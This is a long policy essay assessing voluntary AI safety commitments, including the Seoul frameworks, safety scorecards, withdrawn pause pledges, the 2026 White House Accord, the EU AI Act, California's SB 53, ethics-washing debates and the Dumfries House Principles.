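At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would say what levels of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below them. A company that couldn't stay below them would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

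Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what the 20 did:

| | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | 10 | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 4 (Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu) |
| Later 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 (01.AI, MiniMax) |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight companies in the last two columns, including the three Chinese signatories, as failing to meet the commitment. Some of the others published late or incomplete frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the deadline that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met the commitment. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework in mid-2026.

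Anyone could check these results in an afternoon by looking for each framework online. The promise to stop is harder to check because each company sets its own threshold for stopping. If a company never defines that threshold precisely, outsiders can hardly show that it has been crossed.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. They work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity, and wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

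These percentages measure what the documents commit companies to, not what companies do, so they don't mean that Anthropic kept a third of its promises. Stelling and colleagues also used industries with decades of practice as the benchmark. A company could score badly and still behave well, though outsiders would find it hard to know.

### Later scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, asks experts to grade companies more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers considered evidence on 37 indicators, including survey answers from five of the nine companies. They gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

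Anthropic received 80% from Wang and colleagues, 34% from Stelling and colleagues, and a C+ from the institute's reviewers. These results are compatible because the first measures evidence that a company did what it promised, the second measures how much its framework promises, and the third reflects how safely the reviewers think it behaves. A journalist who quotes one of them should say what it measures.

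The institute's independence from AI companies makes its index useful, but the institute has its own opinions. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company engaged with the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. A company might reasonably refuse to sign that statement and still test its models well. The reviewers also choose their own weights and keep their individual grades confidential, so a company that loses half a grade can't find out exactly why.

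### Promises that companies took back

Reviewers for the July index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

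Google's best-known reversal concerned weapons. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage, Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security.

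Their argument may justify helping a democratic country defend itself, but it doesn't explain why Google dropped the whole list of forbidden uses instead of adding an exception for such countries.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would handle it through its other policies.

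In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In early 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

This argument has some merit, because pausing alone puts a company at a far greater disadvantage than testing alone. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to stop is useful only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, so a company that withdraws the promise as that situation gets closer leaves the public with very little assurance. The institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost".

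Promises that depend on rivals are also fragile. Suppose a company has eight rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping up its safeguards for a year. The chance that all eight do so is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so a clause that releases the company when any rival fails to keep up its safeguards would apply more often than not. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together under identical and verifiable terms. This is a more coherent promise than stopping alone, but nobody yet has the job of verifying compliance, and the companies haven't said what would start or end the pause.

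Companies wrote their first frameworks before they had seen the models those frameworks would cover, and some early rules were probably wrong, so a revision can be a legitimate correction. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily distinguish a correction from a weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them. A company can provide that log with little effort. It can also announce a weaker rule some months before it takes effect and keep models already in training under the old rule, so that it can't weaken a test its newest model is about to fail.

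Buchanan and Keohane's integrity condition doesn't help much here, because a company can always meet it by changing its declared rules before departing from them.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Their promises cover internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

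The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for internal controls and reviews by the boards follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord remains voluntary, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

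The accord improves on the commitments of 2023. Checking whether a company has hired an auditor does not require 30 indicators. The accord also provides for an outside check, which the earlier commitments lacked.

Meeting the December deadline still shows only that an auditor has a contract, so six signed contracts would not show that any audit had been done. The companies choose and pay their auditors, as TRUSTe's and ISO 14001's clients did, but those two schemes turned out very differently. Who chooses and pays the auditors matters less than what they may examine, whether they can talk to staff without a manager present, and whether the public can read their findings. The auditors will also start work before the January standards exist, so they will have little to audit against for at least a few weeks. That may be useful if they help write better standards.

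### Who can make a broken promise costly

When a promise has no legal penalty, other people may still be able to supply a consequence.

Reputation is the quickest means of enforcement. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them. A bad grade hurts a company more if it markets itself as careful. But this also means that the public punishes mostly the companies that made an effort. Anthropic made news by retreating from its promise to pause, and a company that had never made a promise would have avoided that coverage.

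**Employees** can see what outsiders can't. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had planned GPT-4o's launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and had squeezed the testing into a week. Google's staff won the weapons pledge in 2018 but couldn't stop the company from later dropping it. Employees can also lose their jobs for speaking or be legally bound to silence. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A developer could begin to make its promises more credible by letting its staff contradict them.

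Buyers can make a voluntary charter's promises binding by writing them into a contract. If a hospital's purchase agreement requires two outside laboratories to test each model, the hospital can refuse to pay when only one does. This works best for large customers, since monthly subscribers have to accept the supplier's terms.

Buyers sometimes want less caution. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The institute's reviewers criticised some of Anthropic's other military work, but this case is good evidence that a company will sometimes keep a self-imposed limit even when breaking it would be profitable.

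### AI trust marks

Certification lets a buyer rely on someone else's check. Many organisations now offer an AI *trust mark*, a label for systems or companies that meet certain criteria. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examines the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which listed 938 tools in July 2025, including 24 trust or quality marks.

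Most of these marks apply late in a system's life, during testing or use. Few cover design or data collection in much detail. A lender that trained its model on biased records might therefore discover the problem only after building the product, when fixing it costs most. The marks are also aimed mainly at data scientists, developers and business leaders, and rarely at regulators or the public. Papademas and colleagues conclude that companies use the marks to police themselves rather than as an independent check.

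That conclusion goes a little further than the data. The researchers used the OECD's labels and counted how often each category appeared. They didn't visit auditors, look for revoked marks or compare certified systems with uncertified ones. A mark aimed at developers could still involve strict outside inspection. The study shows whom the marks are for. A buyer who wants to know whether a mark deserves trust should also ask how many applicants failed and how many holders have lost it, because a mark that almost nobody loses may attract untrustworthy companies, as the earlier privacy seals showed.

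Papademas and colleagues recommend independent audits and tying marks to contracts or regulation. Both would help, because a company that needs a mark to win a contract loses its eligibility when an auditor withdraws the mark.

### When a false promise is illegal

Consumer law can apply to some voluntary promises because it forbids companies to mislead their customers, even through claims they were not required to make. In the United States, the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. In December 2024, it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias. The company settled and accepted an order against making such claims without evidence.

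Under the European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices, a company that tells customers it is bound by a code of conduct can break the law by ignoring it. This applies if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and if the breach could change what an average consumer decides to buy. The directive also bans companies from displaying a trust mark without authorisation or falsely claiming to have signed a code.

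Consumer law has limited reach over AI commitments. "We are committed to protecting children" is too vague to be false. A sincere promise doesn't become a lie when the company later changes its mind and says so publicly, as Google did when it dropped its weapons pledge. The law also protects people mainly as customers. Few customers choose a chatbot because of its maker's policy on biological weapons, so the law is weakest on the promises that matter most to everyone else. In the United States, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under its general powers. It has to obtain an order and can seek a fine only if the company breaks it.

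Enforcing AI commitments can encourage companies to make vaguer ones. A company is easier to sue when its promises are precise, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will". California adds to this incentive because it can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks. The remedy is to set a minimum for what companies must promise, but someone needs the power to impose it.

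### The case for promises that nobody enforces

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that even an unenforced promise is better than none, partly because companies can adopt one sooner than governments can bring a law into force. The White House commitments fit into three pages, and seven companies had signed them within eight months of ChatGPT's release. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and many of its duties started later. A promise that companies only partly keep in the meantime may prevent some harm.

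Voluntary rules also let people learn what works before anyone makes it compulsory. Several people told Transformer that the commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies. For example, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company had achieved on each of their 65 criteria into a hypothetical framework, which would score 54%, three times the median. When a company says that a safeguard is impractical, a critic can now often point to a competitor that has already promised it. Fewer companies might have experimented with such promises if each one had exposed them to a fine.

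The last argument is that a promise gives the public a standard to hold companies to. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in 2024 that the Seoul commitments would help people judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. His prediction has partly come true. Without the promises, Wang and colleagues would have had to invent their own standards, which companies could have said they never agreed to.

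A public commitment works as a standard only if somebody checks the company against it and the company discloses enough to make that possible. Wang and colleagues warn that a commitment can make a company appear to have acted when it has changed nothing. A parent who hears that 16 companies have promised to protect children may worry less and ask fewer questions, which could leave her worse off than if the companies had promised nothing.

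The argument from speed also weakens with time. In July 2023 it was reasonable to accept vague wording because a better text would have taken months. More than three years later, companies have had time to name their auditors, define their thresholds and publish their changes, none of which needs a new law. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary testing couldn't be enough indefinitely and that the field would need "external assessments with teeth".

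## Whether charters prepare for law or delay it

A legislature can attach penalties to a charter's promises and impose them on companies that never made any. Charters may help a legislature pass such a law, or they may give it an excuse not to start on one.

People who think charters help prepare for law argue that charters give legislators concepts to borrow, let companies try out rules before they become compulsory, and build the agreement needed to pass a bill. *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines* (Héder, 2020) describes the Collingridge dilemma: early in a technology's life, regulators don't know which rules matter, and by the time they know, the technology is widespread and hard to change. Trying out voluntary rules might let regulators learn sooner.

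Critics think charters delay legislation. A company with published principles can claim that it has dealt with the problem, and busy legislators may be glad to believe it.

### What evidence would separate the two claims

A charter can both prepare for a law and delay it. Suppose a law would prevent 100 wrongful loan refusals a year, and a charter delays it by a year. If experience with the charter makes the law 10% more effective, the law prevents 10 more refusals every year and makes up for the delay after ten years in force. If banks also avoid 20 wrongful refusals during the delay by following the charter, the law makes up for the rest in eight years.

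A charter and a law may both mention privacy because both borrowed from older law, so the overlap doesn't show that the charter prepared the way for the law. Better evidence would be a clause that legislators took from the charter in place of something else they had planned. Showing delay requires a record of somebody citing a voluntary measure against a bill, and some sign that legislators who were ready to act then held back. Evidence that they held back is much harder to find.

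### From the Expert Group's guidelines to the AI Act

The European Union left the clearest paper trail. The preamble of its AI Act refers to the Expert Group's 2019 guidelines and lists their seven requirements, most of which have a counterpart among the Act's binding rules:

| Guidelines (2019) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14) |
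| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Providers must manage the quality of their data (Article 10) |
| Transparency | Providers must supply instructions (Article 13), and people must learn that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Providers must check their data for bias (Article 10), and some users must assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) |
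| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Providers must keep documents and logs and run a quality system (Articles 11, 12 and 17) |

Unlike the guidelines, the Act specifies who must do each thing and what happens if they don't. But Article 95 leaves most of the sixth requirement to voluntary codes, and names the EU's own ethics guidelines as a possible source for them.

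The resemblance may make the Expert Group look more influential than it was, because the EU already had laws on data protection and product safety. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the group also complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts when it set out its plans in February 2020.

The Act's definition of AI is better evidence of borrowing. In 2021 the Commission proposed to define AI by a list of programming techniques. The final Act instead covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", wording the OECD adopted for its AI principles in November 2023. Influence probably ran both ways, however, since the OECD revised its definition while the EU was negotiating the Act. The OECD's principles also had a mandate from its member governments, so we can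 infer little about self-declared standards from their success.

Some of the red lines that the Expert Group dropped later became law, at least in part. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* lists four uses of AI that Metzinger and a colleague had wanted to rule out: autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated facial recognition and AI systems that operate in disguise. The Act bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, and requires disclosure when people deal with an AI system. It exempts military systems, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons. The guidelines may have helped keep these subjects on the agenda, but turning some of them into prohibitions took a legislature, which can decide by majority.

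Most of the duties in the table don't apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on one main list of these systems, more than eight years after the guidelines appeared. The EU postponed the duties partly because the voluntary technical standards meant to explain them weren't ready.

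### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It describes the duties of their makers only briefly, so it provides for a code of practice with the details. Independent experts drafted the code with nearly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

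Companies may choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties behind it either way. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that refuse to sign must show compliance another way.

The Act called for the code, so it isn't self-declared, but it builds on documents that were. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks must write a safety framework, much as companies had promised in Seoul. The code also includes measures that most companies had not volunteered. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance means checking that the other three are working, for example through the internal audits that most companies' own frameworks neglected.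 The Commission's report traces these measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries, so AI companies' promises were only one source of the code.

The same report interprets the code by its ordinary meaning, surrounding text and purpose, as a lawyer would a statute. A voluntary text needs to be read this carefully once a regulator relies on it.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026)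 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These inquiries are not penalties, but in 2023 nobody had the power to demand answers about the White House commitments.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 turned the practice of publishing safety frameworks into a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

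| | Seoul commitments (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Companies promised to publish one | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own, but the law defines a catastrophic risk |
| Stopping | Companies promised to stop if they couldn't keep risk below the threshold | No general duty to stop |
| Changes | No set procedure | Companies must publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
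| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Companies must report them to the state, usually within 15 days |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

This supports the claim that voluntary rules prepare for law, because legislators could see that several companies already published frameworks, which made it hard to call the duty impossible. But California made the paperwork compulsory and left out the most demanding promise, which was to stop. A company can still weaken its framework if it explains why, and the maximum fine for one violation is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the main duties cover.

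### The ethics-washing argument

*Ethics washing* means publishing ethical commitments to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the "easy" or "soft" option for governments that couldn't or wouldn't regulate. He described a panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company acted. She blamed the British government for the company receiving 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

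Wagner also criticised the Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. People in the EU already hold those rights, so he asked why the Commission didn't just call for companies to respect them. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them. Companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before it acted, so anyone who wanted a law had a perverse reason to hope for violations.

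Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously, including outside participation, independent oversight and published reasons for decisions. Two of the six bear directly on delay. The framework must not replace human rights, and it must state how it relates to existing law and what happens when the two conflict. A charter could easily go further and state that nobody should treat it as a reason to postpone legislation, which would make it awkward for lobbyists to cite for that purpose.

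Klöver and Fanta report that Metzinger, a member of the Expert Group, believed that companies join ethical debates to postpone or prevent laws, and that politicians sometimes do the same. He extended the charge to universities in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). Yet he considered the group's guidelines the best document on the subject in the world.

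His group is one documented case of work on ethics displacing work on law. It was also supposed to advise on regulation, but it paused that discussion in November 2018 because it feared it wouldn't finish the guidelines in time. The industry association Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, had reason to welcome the pause. The group still delivered its advice in June 2019, when the Commission wanted it, so the pause may have left the experts less time to think but not delayed the law.

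### Lobbying that cited voluntary measures

Companies and governments have cited voluntary measures to argue against binding rules. In a 2022 paper for European officials, which Time magazine later published, OpenAI described its own safeguards as industry-leading and objected to wording in the draft EU AI Act that might class all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. The final Act doesn't class them all as high-risk, but it gives their makers separate duties.

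In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the makers of such models, without penalties at first, instead of the binding rules that the European Parliament wanted. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU and California both adopted binding duties, and California's SB 53 does not contain the general exemption OpenAI requested.

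These cases show that the argument exists and that legislators can resist it. They can't show how often it works, because a successful delay may leave no bill to study. American privacy law is a possible example. The FTC preferred privacy seals to a comprehensive law in 1999, then asked Congress for legislation a year later. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law 25 years after that, so the seals may explain the first year of delay but probably don't explain the rest.

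*Industrial Distraction* (2024), which models how industries mislead the public about the harm they do, describes a mechanism that fits ethics washing. An industry can introduce a "spurious mitigant", something that appears to reduce a harm but doesn't. Suppose AI systems cause 100 units of harm a year, and a law would remove 90% of whatever harm remains, at a cost equivalent to 60 units. The law is worth passing because it would prevent 90 units of harm. If legislators believe that a charter has already halved the harm, they expect the law to prevent only 45 units and reject it. But if the charter has prevented only 5 units, the law would have prevented about 86 and was still worth passing. The legislators reasoned correctly from a false belief about the charter, so checking what companies actually do is important for lawmaking too.

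### Why ethics washing doesn't discredit ethics

Bietti (2020) argues in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that critics who are rightly angry about ethics boards and corporate codes have begun to make the opposite mistake by treating moral philosophy itself as a cover-up, a rival to political action, or academic talk removed from practice. She defends ethics as a way of questioning any practice, including self-regulation.

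She is right, and critics of ethics washing rely on ethics themselves. If they say a company's charter is delaying a necessary law, they have to explain why the law is necessary, which takes a moral argument about whom AI harms and what the company owes them. Wagner seems to agree, since he later wrote with Sylvie Delacroix about how ethics and regulation can support each other.

Harcourt's *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) adds that criticism of AI can become a way to avoid our own responsibility for the values and behaviour of AI systems. For example, a bank's customers can hardly blame its lending model for every prejudice it learned from their society. But the bank chose to use the model, so shared responsibility is no defence against regulation.

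### Whether AI principles are useless

Munn (2022) goes beyond the charge that charters delay law. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, he argues that AI principles fail to reduce harm and are dangerous because they use up money and expertise. Lundgren's *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) disputes most of his premises.

Munn first argues that AI ethics guidelines use words so vague that a company can define them to suit plans it has already made. Even the oil and gas industry, for example, promotes its use of AI as sustainable. Lundgren replies that some guidelines are much more specific, and that a general word can be useful when no single definition suits every case.

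Fairness is an example of what he means. Suppose 50 of 100 loan applicants in group A would default, and 20 of 100 in group B. In each group, a model rejects 80% of the applicants who would default, and 80% of those it rejects would default. It therefore rejects 50 people in A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in B, 4 of them wrongly. That means it wrongly rejects 10 of the 50 good borrowers in A (20%) but only 4 of the 80 in B (5%). An imperfect model can't make all three rates equal when the groups default at different rates. A guideline can require the bank to choose a measure, defend it and publish it.

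That answers the charge of incoherence, but not Munn's question of who gets to decide. Lundgren suggests that customers can avoid a product if they dislike the maker's choice, but admits that this works less well when all the products are similar. He also accuses Munn of picking bad examples, but his own main example is a document he co-wrote. Its more than 70 detailed requirements prove that specific guidelines are possible, but a single document can't show that they are common.

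Munn next argues that principles can't work in an industry and an education system that ignore ethics. His evidence includes a survey of more than 200 experienced women in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances. Lundgren answers that guidelines can require an ethical culture and the involvement of diverse groups. This is his weakest reply, because the companies with the worst cultures are the least likely to adopt such a requirement or mean it.

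Munn and Lundgren nearly agree on enforcement. Munn says principles lack consequences and cites the legal scholar Paul Nemitz, who wants legislation to follow ethics quickly. Lundgren accepts that guidelines have no force alone, but thinks other institutions can enforce them. He notes that guidelines can lead to standards and standards to regulation, and that a company could make its promise legally binding. His defence of guidelines therefore depends on the law following them.

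Munn also doubts that anyone can turn principles into working products. He cites interviews at five companies where everyone called ethics important but nobody said their AI development took it into account. Lundgren thinks this objection asks too much of guidelines, which needn't describe the technical solution as long as a non-expert can tell whether a product meets the requirement. That standard is sensible but harder to meet than he suggests, as the disagreements between Wang and colleagues' two scorers showed.

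Munn's last premise is that writing principles takes effort away from better work, such as auditing and documenting datasets. Lundgren's closest reply is that many guidelines already ask for audits and transparency, but a guideline can ask for an audit without funding one. Munn assumes a fixed budget, though, and doesn't show that the people who write principles would otherwise have been auditing models.

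"Useless" is too strong given the AI Act, which Munn couldn't have read in its final form. The word may still fit the many charters that no legislature or company uses.

### What happened to Internet bills of rights

Many earlier declarations about technology neither prepared for a law nor noticeably delayed one. Yilma compares AI principles with Internet bills of rights, documents that adapt human rights to the digital world. In 2017, for example, the campaign group Article 19 declared rights to anonymity and encryption, and a "right to hack".

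Interest in these documents rose after scandals and then faded. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies, and campaigners responded with many declarations. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, called for a digital Magna Carta in 2014. The crowdsourced drafting campaign that followed produced the Contract for the Web in November 2019, which sets out nine principles for governments, companies and citizens. Yilma finds that it has since lost prominence.

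Brazil was the main exception. Its Marco Civil began as something like a bill of rights for the Internet and became a statute in 2014, covering matters such as Internet access and net neutrality. Law also influenced declarations. Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to the integrity and confidentiality of information systems in 2008, and many declarations then adopted it.

Yilma blames the movement's decline on the lack of an institution to sustain the discussion, settle what terms mean and bring in people whom drafters had left out. He sees the same weakness in AI principles, whose drafters rarely respond to each other, and suggests that UNESCO or the OECD could lead. He also thinks AI drafters should follow the Internet declarations in drawing on existing human rights law, spelling out broad rights such as privacy, and including companies among those responsible for protecting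 them.

His diagnosis is plausible, but nearly all his cases lacked an institution, so they can't show that one would have saved them. He also doesn't say how the institution would work. Brazil's declaration lasted because a legislature passed it, and an institution without power might only produce better-organised declarations.

### Whether a legislature can cure a bad origin

Yilma thinks only legislatures in democratic societies give norms full legitimacy. If so, enacting a charter's clause into law might fix whatever was wrong with how it was written.

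Once a clause in a charter becomes law, the duty to obey it mostly stops depending on who wrote the charter. Héder describes how an American engineering association wrote a safety code for steam boilers in 1884, after many deadly explosions, and how the code became law in 1907 with its technical details. Factory owners then had to obey it even if they thought the engineers had been arrogant or unrepresentative. Similarly, an employer legally required to check a hiring system for bias can't be excused on the grounds that the Expert Group had too many industry members.

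The remedy doesn't extend to the rest of the document. The AI Act mentions the Expert Group's guidelines in its preamble, but this doesn't oblige anyone to follow the parts that legislators left out. A bias in the original draft can also survive a vote, since legislators who start from a charter may never consider what its drafters omitted. The remedy works better when legislators hear from the people the drafters missed and can change the text.

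It also matters whether legislators enact a text or only refer to one that somebody else can change. Brazil's legislators knew which rules they were voting for. The AI Act gives legal weight to future standards, so legislators approved a procedure without seeing the rules it would produce. SB 53 goes further, because each company writes and revises the framework that the state enforces against it. California's legislators voted to make companies follow the frameworks they publish, which gives that duty a democratic origin, but they never voted on how much risk a company may accept.

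## Four AI charters assessed against the tests

Most charters never become law, so readers have to judge them as they stand. The four documents assessed here come from a royal summit, a group of authors' organisations, a company and a single researcher. Each gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each test:

| Test | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open process | Outsiders can't see how the text took shape | Named bodies that answer to affected people helped write it | The drafters published a draft and answered comments |
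| Expertise | The authors have no relevant knowledge | They have relevant knowledge, but with a gap or doubtful standing | Their knowledge and standing both fit what they ask |
| Adoption | Nobody has taken it up | Others have endorsed, signed or cited it | It has become an internal rule or changed a product |
| Enforcement | Nobody checks and a breach has no set consequence | Somebody can act on a breach, but with limited independence or power | An independent checker can trigger a real penalty |

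### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. Stan (2026) reported in *We will not lose control of our destiny* that nobody made commitments there. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed a text in confidential talks with participants and published it on 4 December.

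Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. The first, that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", commits nobody to any action. Others set demanding goals in general terms, such as that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. The remaining headings cover caution at the frontier, service to people and the environment, responsible use of power, human accountability, the physical world, fulfilling work and education.

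The practical notes under the headings are more definite. Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that one of them calls for a right of appeal to a human whenever AI plays a part in high-stakes decisions about health, justice, education or security. A hospital would fail that requirement if a patient it refused to treat couldn't reach a person with the power to change the decision. But the duty would fall mainly on hospitals, courts and schools, while the only organisations Ditchley names as contributors are technology companies.

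Press reports differ on whether the principles call for human control of AI or for accountability. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that humans must always be in control of AI because the "stakes are ultimate". The heading Thesis9 gives is about accountability, which is a weaker demand, since a bank manager can be accountable for a trading system she cannot stop in time.

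#### Whether any company signed

Signing the principles would turn them from advice into a commitment. LaCasse, citing the BBC, reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, but adds that it is unclear how binding the principles are.

The organisers describe the companies' role differently. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says people from these companies contributed to the principles and doesn't mention signatures. In *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, D'Cruz (2026) thanks those who "contributed", writing on behalf of the King's Foundation, which has its headquarters at the estate. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred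 AI* (2026), says the guidelines were "developed with" the companies.

KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* also repeats an AI Weekly report that no firm formally signed the principles and that royal sources called the companies' involvement "voluntary support". This account is second-hand, but it fits the organisers' wording, and no list of signatures has come to light. The companies most likely helped to write the principles without signing them.

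The difference matters because contributors may not accept every clause. The King said the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

#### How the principles do on the tests

The talks were confidential, so outsiders can't find out what that disagreement was about or who gave way. The principles therefore score 0 for process, although people from government, universities and charities also took part.

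They get 1 for expertise. Some contributors build the most capable models, but they were helping to set limits for their own employers, and readers can't tell who wrote which clause. The King's involvement adds prestige but no knowledge of AI and no mandate. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that the meetings were partly due to the cachet of Buckingham Palace and Britain's independence from the United States and China. These factors help explain why executives came, but they don't give anyone a reason to obey the text.

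The principles also get 1 for adoption, because organisations have publicly supported them. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, and Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, both welcomed them. Lazar added that engineers now had to put them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by monitoring systems as they change. The principles are only a day old, so that work can't be expected to have been done yet.

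The principles get 0 for enforcement. Thesis9 reports that no body checks whether companies follow them and that breaking them carries no penalty. Ditchley would reply that it never meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Constantin (2026) explains in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that Ditchley offers values and limits against which companies and governments can judge their choices.

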